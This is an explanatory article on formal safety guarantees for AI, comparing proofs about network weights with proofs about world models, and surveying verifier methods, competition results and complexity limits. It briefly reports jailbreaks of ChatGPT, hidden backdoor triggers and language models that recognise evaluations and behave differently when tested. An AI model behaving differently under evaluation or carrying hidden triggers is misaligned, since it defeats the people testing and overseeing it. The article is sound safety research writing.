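# Safety guarantees for AI: proving properties of a world model or of a neural network's weights

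## What would a safety guarantee for an AI system be a guarantee about?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a precise statement about what the system will do, or about what will happen when people use it, together with a mathematical proof of that statement. Stating a property precisely and proving that a system has it is called formal verification, and a computer usually checks the proof. Engineers have long used this method on chip designs and small, critical pieces of software. Since about 2023, a group of researchers has argued that advanced AI needs such guarantees and that the tests developers now rely on cannot provide them. Most of their critics agree that the tests are inadequate but doubt that proofs would solve the problem. Much of the disagreement is about what the proof would apply to, which could be the neural network inside the AI system or a mathematical description of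 the world in which the system acts.

### Networks, weights and the limits of testing

A neural network is a function made up of many simple arithmetic steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns numbers. Each step multiplies some numbers by fixed factors, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple cut-off or curve to the sum. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the output of a network N as N(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of weights.

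A training procedure adjusts a neural network's weights over many rounds until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. The result is a list of numbers, billions of them in a language model, with no comments or labels to explain what they do. The numbers determine what the network computes, but a person can learn almost nothing about that computation by reading them.

Developers therefore find out what a network does mainly by trying it. They run it on collections of test cases and use "red teams" to hunt for inputs that bring out bad behaviour. These tests can reveal real failures, but when they find none, the result covers only the inputs that someone tried, which are a tiny fraction of those possible. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel can take 256^784 forms, a number with 1,889 digits. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse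 and colleagues (2024) point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. They add that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a network that is as hard to find as a cipher is to break.

Tests can still support a statistical claim. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The usual 95 per cent bound is looser, at about three per million.) But the inference holds only while road conditions stay like those in the test, and human drivers may well become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. Some language models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid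 Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press notice for an expert review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Tests of such a model may therefore measure behaviour that users will never see.

### What a proof adds

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, suppose a small network takes an input x between 0 and 1. One unit computes max(0, 2x − 1), another computes max(0, 1 − x), and the output is their sum. Testing x = 0, ½ and 1 gives outputs of 1, ½ and 1, but doesn't show what happens at other inputs, such as 0.7. Algebra gives the output for every input. If x is at most ½, the first unit is zero and the output is 1 − x. If x is above ½, the output is (2x − 1) + (1 − x), which is x. So the output always stays between ½ and 1.

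A verifier, the procedure that establishes such facts, may be less precise than this. Suppose it tracks only the range of each unit separately. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the verifier concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but loose. It proves that the output never exceeds 2, but the verifier has to return "unknown" for the claim that the output never exceeds 1, even though that claim is true.

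Such a verifier is sound, because it never reports something as safe when it is unsafe under the verifier's own model of the system. It is not complete, because it cannot settle every case it is given. Safety depends on soundness. Incompleteness makes a verifier less useful, and one that returns "unknown" to every question is worthless even though it is sound. The loose range from 0 to 2 is an over-approximation, a description that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

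Even a proof about a network's weights is a proof about a mathematical model of the network, and somebody has to check that the model fits the machine. The algebra above treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. Szász and colleagues give an example in a common number format, with rounding downwards, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. A deployed network performs long sums whose order depends on hardware and software and can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that correctly bounds the exact, theoretical network may not bound the deployed one.

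### Two statements one could prove

The first possible target is the network. Let X be a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The statement to prove is:

∀x ∈ X: N(x; θ) ∈ Y

This means that for every input in X, the network with weights θ returns an output in Y. Proving this is usually called *neural network verification*, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives "adversarial robustness" as perhaps its most famous case. In that case, X contains every input that differs from a given one, such as a picture of a stop sign, by at most a small amount ε, and Y contains the outputs that put an input in the same class as the given one. This target is attractive because everything needed to state it is available. The weights are in a file, and people choose X and Y. That doesn't settle whether anyone can carry out the proof when θ contains billions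 of numbers.

The drawback is that people seldom care about outputs for their own sake. Suppose a small network controls a shower. It takes in the temperature of the hot supply and returns a flow of hot water. An input-output property might be that the network never lets through more than 6 litres of hot water a minute when the supply is at 60 °C. The weights determine whether that is true. But the bather wants the water never to go above 45 °C. If 6 litres a minute of hot water mix with 4 litres a minute of cold water at 10 °C, the mixture comes to (6 × 60 + 4 × 10) / 10 = 40 °C. Then somebody flushes a toilet elsewhere in the house, the cold flow drops to 2 litres a minute, and the mixture rises to (6 × 60 + 2 × 10) / 8 = 47.5 °C. The network's output hasn't changed, and the input-output property still holds. Analysing the weights θ could not have revealed this problem, because the cold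 flow depends on the plumbing outside the network.

Dalrymple and colleagues draw the distinction in general terms: without a world model one can verify only properties of inputs and outputs, while the properties of interest often concern "input-outcome relations". A world model is a mathematical description of how actions affect the part of the world that matters for safety. Write M(s, a) for the set of outcomes that a world model M allows when the system takes action a in situation s. Write φ for the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The second possible target is then:

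∀w ∈ M(s, a): w satisfies φ

In words, every outcome that M allows after the action meets the specification. In the shower, a is the flow of hot water, φ is "the water stays at or below 45 °C", and M is the mixing formula plus an assumption about the cold supply. If M fixes the cold flow at 4 litres, the proof for 6 litres of hot water succeeds, but the water still scalds the bather when a flush reduces the cold flow. M is then an unsound world model, meaning that it leaves out something that can happen. Suppose M instead allows any cold flow between 2 and 4 litres, without saying how likely each value is. Allowing several possibilities without assigning them probabilities is called nondeterminism, and a proof must cover all of them. The proof for 6 litres now fails, as it should. The largest hot flow that can be proved safe is a little over 4.6 litres, which gives a lukewarm 37 °C when nobody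 is flushing. Allowing more outcomes in the model makes the guarantee more likely to hold in the real house, but it limits the bather to a cooler shower.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker forms of the second statement, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that the outcome violates φ.

The second statement does not contain the weights θ, so its proof would be the same whether the action came from a network, a person or a random choice. A gatekeeper, meaning a checker between the AI system and the world that lets through only outputs shown to meet the specification, needs the situation, the action, M and φ. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues can hold that a quantitative guarantee is available even for an AI system that nobody can interpret. However, the proof can leave out the weights only when something checks each action as it comes. A proof made in advance that the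 system will choose a safe action in every situation has N(s; θ) where the second statement has a, so it depends on the weights.

The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, written by an advocate of formal methods, names two kinds of failure. A "spec-implementation gap" occurs when the computer doesn't do what the specification requires. A "world-spec gap" occurs when the computer meets the specification, but the specification itself is wrong. A proof can close the first kind of gap. The shower with the fixed cold flow is an example of the second.

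### How the dispute arose

*Provably Safe Systems* started the present argument in September 2023. In it, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, argued that mathematical proof is the only path to AI that is both as capable as people and reliably under their control. They reasoned that even a very intelligent system cannot prove a falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little computation, however hard the proof was to find. People could therefore require an inscrutable system to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends, and have simple, trusted hardware check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro had little hope of proving things about large networks directly, because the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They proposed instead to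 extract the algorithms that training had produced, rewrite them as ordinary code and prove properties of the code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed in May 2024. Its seventeen authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The lead authors were David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, and Joar Skalse of Oxford. The paper gave the family of approaches its name, guaranteed safe AI, and its three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that relates the AI system to both.

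Within months, Andrew Dickson raised an objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), an essay published in August on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete rules of that sort. His objection concerns M in the notation above. One of his examples was the lander of the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail, but that result did not cover the landing itself.

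The other complaint, about θ, came from Zac Hatfield-Dodds in an October 2024 talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He spoke at a two-day gathering in Santa Cruz of 160 researchers and leaders from universities, industry, government and nonprofits (*Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024). PyCon, a Python programming conference, lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but he told his audience that he was not speaking for his employer. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that lets programmers state a property their code should always have and then automatically searches for inputs that break it. He estimated that it had about a million users. He said that he liked formal verification and wanted it in the portfolio of approaches, but objected to papers that over-claim.

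His first reason was that "model weights are just completely intractable to reason about". His second was that using a world model instead only moves the problem, since advocates of this approach must show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He also thought that formally verified software, though worthwhile, would not compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best, and so could not replace work on the safety of general AI.

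Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, answered Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and other critics in early 2025. She had co-founded and led PIBBSS, a research organisation that brings ideas from other sciences into AI safety, before leaving to join ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple, a move she announced in *New Executive Team & Board*. According to her profile at MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers, she now runs that programme, which has a budget of about £60 million.

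She largely agreed that proving properties of the weights is intractable, but she did not count this as a central objection because guaranteed safe AI approaches "do not seek to make guarantees about large AI models". Their guarantees concern the formal world model. She allowed that the world model "might contain parts that are represented by small neural nets", though none close in size to the models that people in AI safety generally worry about.

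Her answer replaces the first statement with the second, which is logically valid for a large model behind a gatekeeper. Allowing small networks complicates this. If a network with weights θ′ helps determine which outcomes M allows, then M is sound only if that network's outputs exclude nothing that can really happen. Establishing this requires reasoning about the smaller network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. How much this matters depends on how small these networks are and what they describe.

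In *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds objected to how advocates of the programme treat its scope. He said that when they discuss feasibility, they have in mind well-understood, closed domains that exclude natural language, but when they argue for the programme's importance, they invoke the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He granted that the two claims often come from different people.

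## What can be proved by reasoning about a network's weights?

Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann largely agree that nobody can prove much about a large model from its weights. More can be proved about small networks. For about ten years, researchers have written programs that try to prove that every input in a set X leads to an output in an acceptable set Y. Such a program returns "holds", "violated" (with an input that shows the violation) or "unknown". The methods are simple enough to follow by hand on a network with two units.

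### Bounds that pass from layer to layer

Most of the networks that verifiers handle use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). Consider the network

N(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2.

Up to x = 1, the second unit is zero, so N(x) = x. Above 1, both units are active and N(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of the output is therefore [0, 1]. Suppose a verifier has to prove the weaker claim that the output never exceeds 1.2.

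*Interval bound propagation* computes a lower and an upper limit for each step of the network in turn. The first unit lies in [0, 2]. The input to the second unit, x − 1, lies in [−1, 1], so the second unit lies in [0, 1]. The output is the first unit minus the second, so its lower limit is 0 − 1 = −1 and its upper limit is 2 − 0 = 2. The interval [−1, 2] contains the true range but doesn't prove the property. An output of 2 would need x = 2 in the first unit and x ≤ 1 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x, but the intervals don't record that.

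A *zonotope* keeps that record. It expresses every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that each vary between −1 and 1. Here x = 1 + e₁. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that multiplying by weights and adding keeps such an expression exact. A "stable" ReLU, one whose input cannot change sign, also keeps it exact. The first unit is stable and equals 1 + e₁. The second is unstable because its input, e₁, can have either sign, so the verifier replaces the unit with a sloping band that covers it, ½e₁ + ¼ + ¼e₂, where the new term e₂ accounts for the band's width. Subtraction gives N = ¾ + ½e₁ − ¼e₂, which lies between 0 and 1.5. This range is tighter than the one from intervals but still too loose to prove the bound of 1.2. In a deep network every unstable unit adds another term, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*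 (2021) notes that capping the number of terms saves time but makes the result less precise.

A *linear relaxation* encloses each unstable unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is x/2 and the output is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never below 0. The lower line is α(x − 1), so the output is at most x − α(x − 1). This upper bound is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − α. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 2, the same as plain intervals, but setting α = 1 lowers it to 1, which proves the property. CROWN is a widely used linear relaxation method. Its extension α-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps much as training adjusts weights.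 In a large network, there are seldom values of α that make the bound exact.

Computer scientists call this general technique abstract interpretation. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition that makes it sound. Let a be a shape such as a box or zonotope, γ(a) the set of actual values inside it, T a step of the network and T♯ the corresponding operation on shapes. Then the verifier needs

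T(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T♯(a)).

That is, every value that the real step can produce must lie inside the new shape. If this holds at each step, the final shape contains every possible output, so anything true of every point in the shape is true of every output. Intervals, zonotopes and linear relaxations all meet this condition, so they are sound. None is complete, because the final shape may contain outputs, such as 1.5 above, that the network never produces.

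### Exact answers and the cost of splitting

A complete method has to treat the two cases of an unstable unit separately, which in the example means splitting at x = 1. On [0, 1] the second unit is zero and N(x) = x, and on [1, 2] N(x) = 1. N is linear on each piece, so a zonotope or a linear relaxation is exact there, and combining the pieces gives the true range [0, 1]. Plain intervals would still give [0, 2] on the right-hand piece, because they don't track that both units depend on the same x.

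One way to organise the cases is to use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, explain that the verifier combines the network with the negation of the property. In the example, the solver looks for an x between 0 and 2 with relu(x) − relu(x − 1) > 1.2. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that there is none, the property holds.

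Integer programming does the same with a variable b, either 0 or 1, for each unstable unit. The unit's output y must satisfy four constraints: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub and y ≤ z − l(1 − b). Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0, which reproduces the ReLU exactly. If b can also take values between 0 and 1, the constraints allow everything up to the upper line of the linear relaxation, so the exact and approximate problems differ only in whether each b must be a whole number.

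Both kinds of solver are sound and complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time, but the number of cases can be very large. A network with 300 undecided units has up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10^90. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

*Branch and bound* tries to avoid visiting most of the combinations:

1. Compute cheap bounds for the whole input set, and stop if they prove the property.
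2. Otherwise search for a counterexample, usually by following the gradient towards worse outputs.
3. If the search finds nothing, choose an undecided unit and create two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
4. Compute new bounds for each subproblem, discard those in which the property now holds, and split the rest again.

If the bounds settle a subproblem after ten splits, the procedure doesn't need to split the other 290 units there, so it avoids checking up to 2^290 combinations separately. Once every unit in a ReLU network has a fixed state, the network is linear, so with a final exact check the procedure must end with an answer, though it may take far too long. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team based at the University of Illinois. Its β component includes the constraint from each split when it calculates the bounds, which lets a graphics processor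 handle many subproblems together.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 smaller boxes, which is manageable. Halving each of the 3,072 input ranges of a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture gives 2^3072 boxes. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, and splitting on units suits image classifiers.

### The aircraft networks

Guy Katz and four colleagues introduced Reluplex, the best-known early solver, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that don't match the ReLU function. It then fixes these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when the fixes keep failing.

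Their test case was a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers, about 13,000 weights, and five outputs. Each output is a score for one piece of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

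*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten properties as a test set that verifiers still use. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools settled all 186. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds on many of the problems. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

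The ACAS Xu proofs are a good example of what reasoning about weights can offer. Each property covers a whole region of possible encounters between aircraft. Because the inputs are physical quantities, aviation experts can read a property and judge whether it is the right one. Few other networks have such a small number of inputs with such clear meanings.

### What the tools can settle now

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Anyone may propose a set of problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams choose a machine with a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The rules nominally limit each problem set to six hours in total. A correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

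Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent) in the main track of 2026, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The problem sets changed between the two years, so the difference between the totals doesn't measure progress. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

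The following table gives the winner's results on eight of the 24 problem sets in that track.

| Problem set | Weights | Property | Time limit per problem | Proved / violated / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | limits on the advice over a region of encounters | 116 s | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | same class for every point in a box around rephrasings | 20 s | 418 / 662 / 0 |
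| NN4Sys (parts of computer systems) | 33,000 to 37 million | bounded error; larger input gives larger output | about 110 s on average | 194 / 0 / 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | same class under tiny camera movements | about 210 s on average | 93 / 6 / 1 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | same class when 1 to 150,528 input values change slightly | 20 min on average | 18 / 0 / 0 |
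| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same class under small changes to all pixels | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| ViT (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | same class under small changes to all pixels | 100 s | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | same class under changes to all pixels | 480 s | 0 / 36 / 9 |

The number of weights does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, and the winner proved every property set for it, but some of those properties allow a change to only one pixel. Such a change can leave most units stable, so few need to be split into cases. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth of the size, yet no tool proved any property of them. Their units use a sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1. When the input to such a unit might fall on either side of zero, a simple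 bound shows only that the output lies between −1 and 1.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations need the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines to fit on a single processor. They adapted two techniques that developers use to train large models across several machines.

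The 94 per cent figure also depends on the mix of problems. The 1,080 safeNLP problems make up nearly a third of the track, and they concern networks with only 128 hidden units. Without them, the winner's share is 91 per cent. The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, give a clearer idea of how many of the other problems need sophisticated methods. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It produced 544 proofs, a little over a quarter of the winner's number.

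Training a network to have tight bounds can make it easier to verify, but lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5 per cent of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66 per cent would keep their correct class under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 35 per cent would keep their correct class under any such change. Even with these networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts reached the 1,000-second time limit. The textbook mentioned earlier reports that, in theory, any network has a close substitute for which even plain intervals work well, but the known construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain.

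### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN 1. The count includes both reports of "holds" for a false property, which make a tool unsound, and reports of "violated" without a valid counterexample, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

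SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples and an optimiser, so its range may be too narrow. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 it had 55 incorrect results when the organisers required counterexamples to violate the property exactly, and 437 when they also accepted near misses within one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues tried the looser rule because rounding made the same input violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

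It is hard to catch a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds, because the report usually includes nothing to check. The organisers usually discover the error only when another tool finds a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. One problem set, SoundnessBench, therefore contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the standard search methods. The winner's one incorrect result was on this set, as were eight of NeuralSAT's.

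On the competition's small-transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Before the competition, the designers had removed the pictures for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that printed "holds" every time would probably also have scored 200. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other problem sets, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that it proved all 200 properties. The organisers eventually want to require a proof certificate with every "holds", so that a small separate program can check it.

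### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, a type of network in which a step called attention sets how much each word draws on the others. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and then applies exponentials, so bounds loosen much faster than in a network built from ReLUs.

The transformers in the competition are tiny image classifiers with two or three layers. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and simplified one normalisation step, because ordinary versions would have been too hard to verify. The networks classify about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. The properties allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, and the designers left out cases that basic linear bounds could already prove. The winner's score of 123 out of 200 therefore covers only the harder cases, but the networks have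 fewer than 80,000 weights.

Researchers have also begun to verify parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines attention in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 124 million weights, fewer than VGGNet16. CROWN certified 0.2 per cent of 480 queries about attention in the second of GPT-2's twelve layers, with perturbations of at most 0.001. A method based on polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges, certified 47.9 per cent.

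Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded how far single components of GPT-2 and several newer small models can differ from the simpler stand-ins that people use to interpret them. Each proof starts at the layer being studied, not at the user's text, and covers a set of internal values built around those that a sample of rephrased sentences produced there. They explain that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model" because the bounds become too loose to be useful after many layers. They propose to verify each block separately and then show that the outputs of one block always fall within the set of inputs assumed for the next. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the sets they can handle are still about five times too small for this.

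Verification can fail because the property is false, as well as because of looseness. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. In those cases, no verifier could prove that swapping in the synonym leaves the prediction unchanged.

In the safeNLP problems, the proof covers a small classifier but not the language model that produces its inputs. The designers used an existing model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and trained a small network to classify the lists. One version recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and another deals with medical questions. The designers generated rephrasings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The task is to determine whether every point in the box gets the correct class. A rephrasing that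 the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Dolcetti and colleagues contrast competition networks with language models, which can have hundreds of billions of weights. That is more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16 has. Nobody has proved a robustness property even for the whole of GPT-2.

### How robustness differs from safety

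About two thirds of the main-track problems in 2026 concern local robustness, which means that a classifier's answer stays the same for inputs close to a chosen example. This property matters when an attacker can tamper with inputs or a sensor is noisy, but it is much weaker than what people usually mean by safety.

A proof that a network's output stays the same doesn't show that the output is right, since a network that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust. The proofs are also local, so a proof about one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover another taken a second later. The regions they cover can be small. Some of the MetaRoom properties cover camera movements of only a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of only a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, much less than a robot's camera moves with every step.

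People choose such properties partly because they are easy to write down. Someone who wants to prove that a chatbot never helps a user make a weapon would first have to define, in terms of lists of numbers, every request for such help and every answer that provides it, which would be difficult even with a faster verifier. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that identifying and formalising the properties worth verifying is already difficult for generative models.

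Some competition problems do concern the consequences of a network's outputs. In one set, networks propose settings for an electricity grid, and the property to be proved is that no proposal breaks the limits on power flow and voltage by more than a set tolerance. This can't be proved from the weights alone because the flows depend on the physics of the grid, so the designers attached a block to each network that computes the violations from the grid's equations, which include sines and cosines. In another set, networks serve as safety certificates for control systems, and the designers built in a description of how the controlled system moves. In both cases the verifier analyses the weights together with a world model, and a mistake in the model's equations would undermine the guarantee even if the analysis of the weights were correct.

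## Are the weights of a large model too complex to reason about?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* calls model weights intractable, and people give four reasons for this view. Verifying networks is hard in the complexity-theory sense, large models are far bigger than anything verifiers can handle, computers round numbers that proofs treat as exact, and nobody has formally defined the behaviour most worth proving. These reasons need separate answers. A much faster computer, for example, would help verifiers handle larger models but would not provide a definition of harm.

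### Worst-case complexity

In *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver for the aircraft networks, Katz and his colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means the running time grows only as some power of the size of the problem. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open, though most researchers expect that none exists.

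The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identifies and repairs gaps in the original argument. One version of their proof needs only one hidden layer and is short enough to follow by hand.

A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Give each variable an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each variable the network computes

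relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½),

which is the distance of x from ½. It reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. For the clause "A or B or not C", the network computes the penalty

relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = relu(c − a − b).

The penalty is 1 when a = b = 0 and c = 1, the only combination of 0s and 1s that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven. The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the penalties. With n variables, the output is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is broken. For the single clause above, setting a = 1 and b = c = 0 gives the maximum, 1½, while a = b = 0 and c = 1 gives ½.

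A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below n/2 could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The network has two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so a puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600 ReLUs, only twice as many as an ACAS Xu network has.

When a network violates a property, there is always a short proof of the violation. Sälzer and Lange use the list of active units, which leaves a set of linear constraints that a computer can solve quickly. Nobody knows an equally short proof for every property that holds. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) classes safety verification as coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Unless the two classes are the same, some properties that hold have no short proof.

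NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every complete verifier is slow on some networks, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a particular trained network is among them. The proof builds its networks from 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. 3-SAT is itself NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve industrial puzzles of this kind with millions of variables. The time needed to solve the ACAS Xu problems fell from days to seconds within a decade, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

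### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the worst case must be. To get more precise answers, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every method for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, no verification method can do essentially better on all ReLU networks than checking their linear regions one by one. A ReLU network divides its input space into these regions and is linear on each. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50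 units, that expression is 50^30, or about 10^51. This is still too many to enumerate, but it is far below the 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, because five inputs can produce only a small share of them.

Their revised version is dated 3 September 2026. On 26 October OpenAI announced that ETH is false. Anthropic released its own refutation the same week, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced versions that the proof checker Lean can verify. According to Cook (2026), a simpler refutation was available a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

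The enumeration bound therefore no longer has support, though it may still be true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes this point about all results that relied on ETH in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The NP-completeness of network verification never depended on ETH. Froese and colleagues also have evidence against the existence of an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with the number of inputs and modestly with the size of the network. That evidence rests on a different assumption, which the refutation does not settle.

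OpenAI's algorithm gives verifiers no practical benefit. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating a neural network also creates too many, because every multiplication must be encoded bit by bit.

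### An impossibility theorem for alignment

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues for the much stronger conclusion that formally certifying an AI system's alignment is impossible when the system must behave correctly on an open-ended range of inputs. It uses two theorems to support a trilemma, in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, although any two of these are possible together.

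One theorem is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be fast. For ReLU networks, Agarwal derives this from NP-completeness, assuming that P and NP differ. For systems that can carry out any computation, the proof uses Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no program can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem doesn't cover deployed language models, which have limited context windows and finite numerical precision. GPT-2, for instance, reads at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of possible full-length inputs is finite, about 10^4814.

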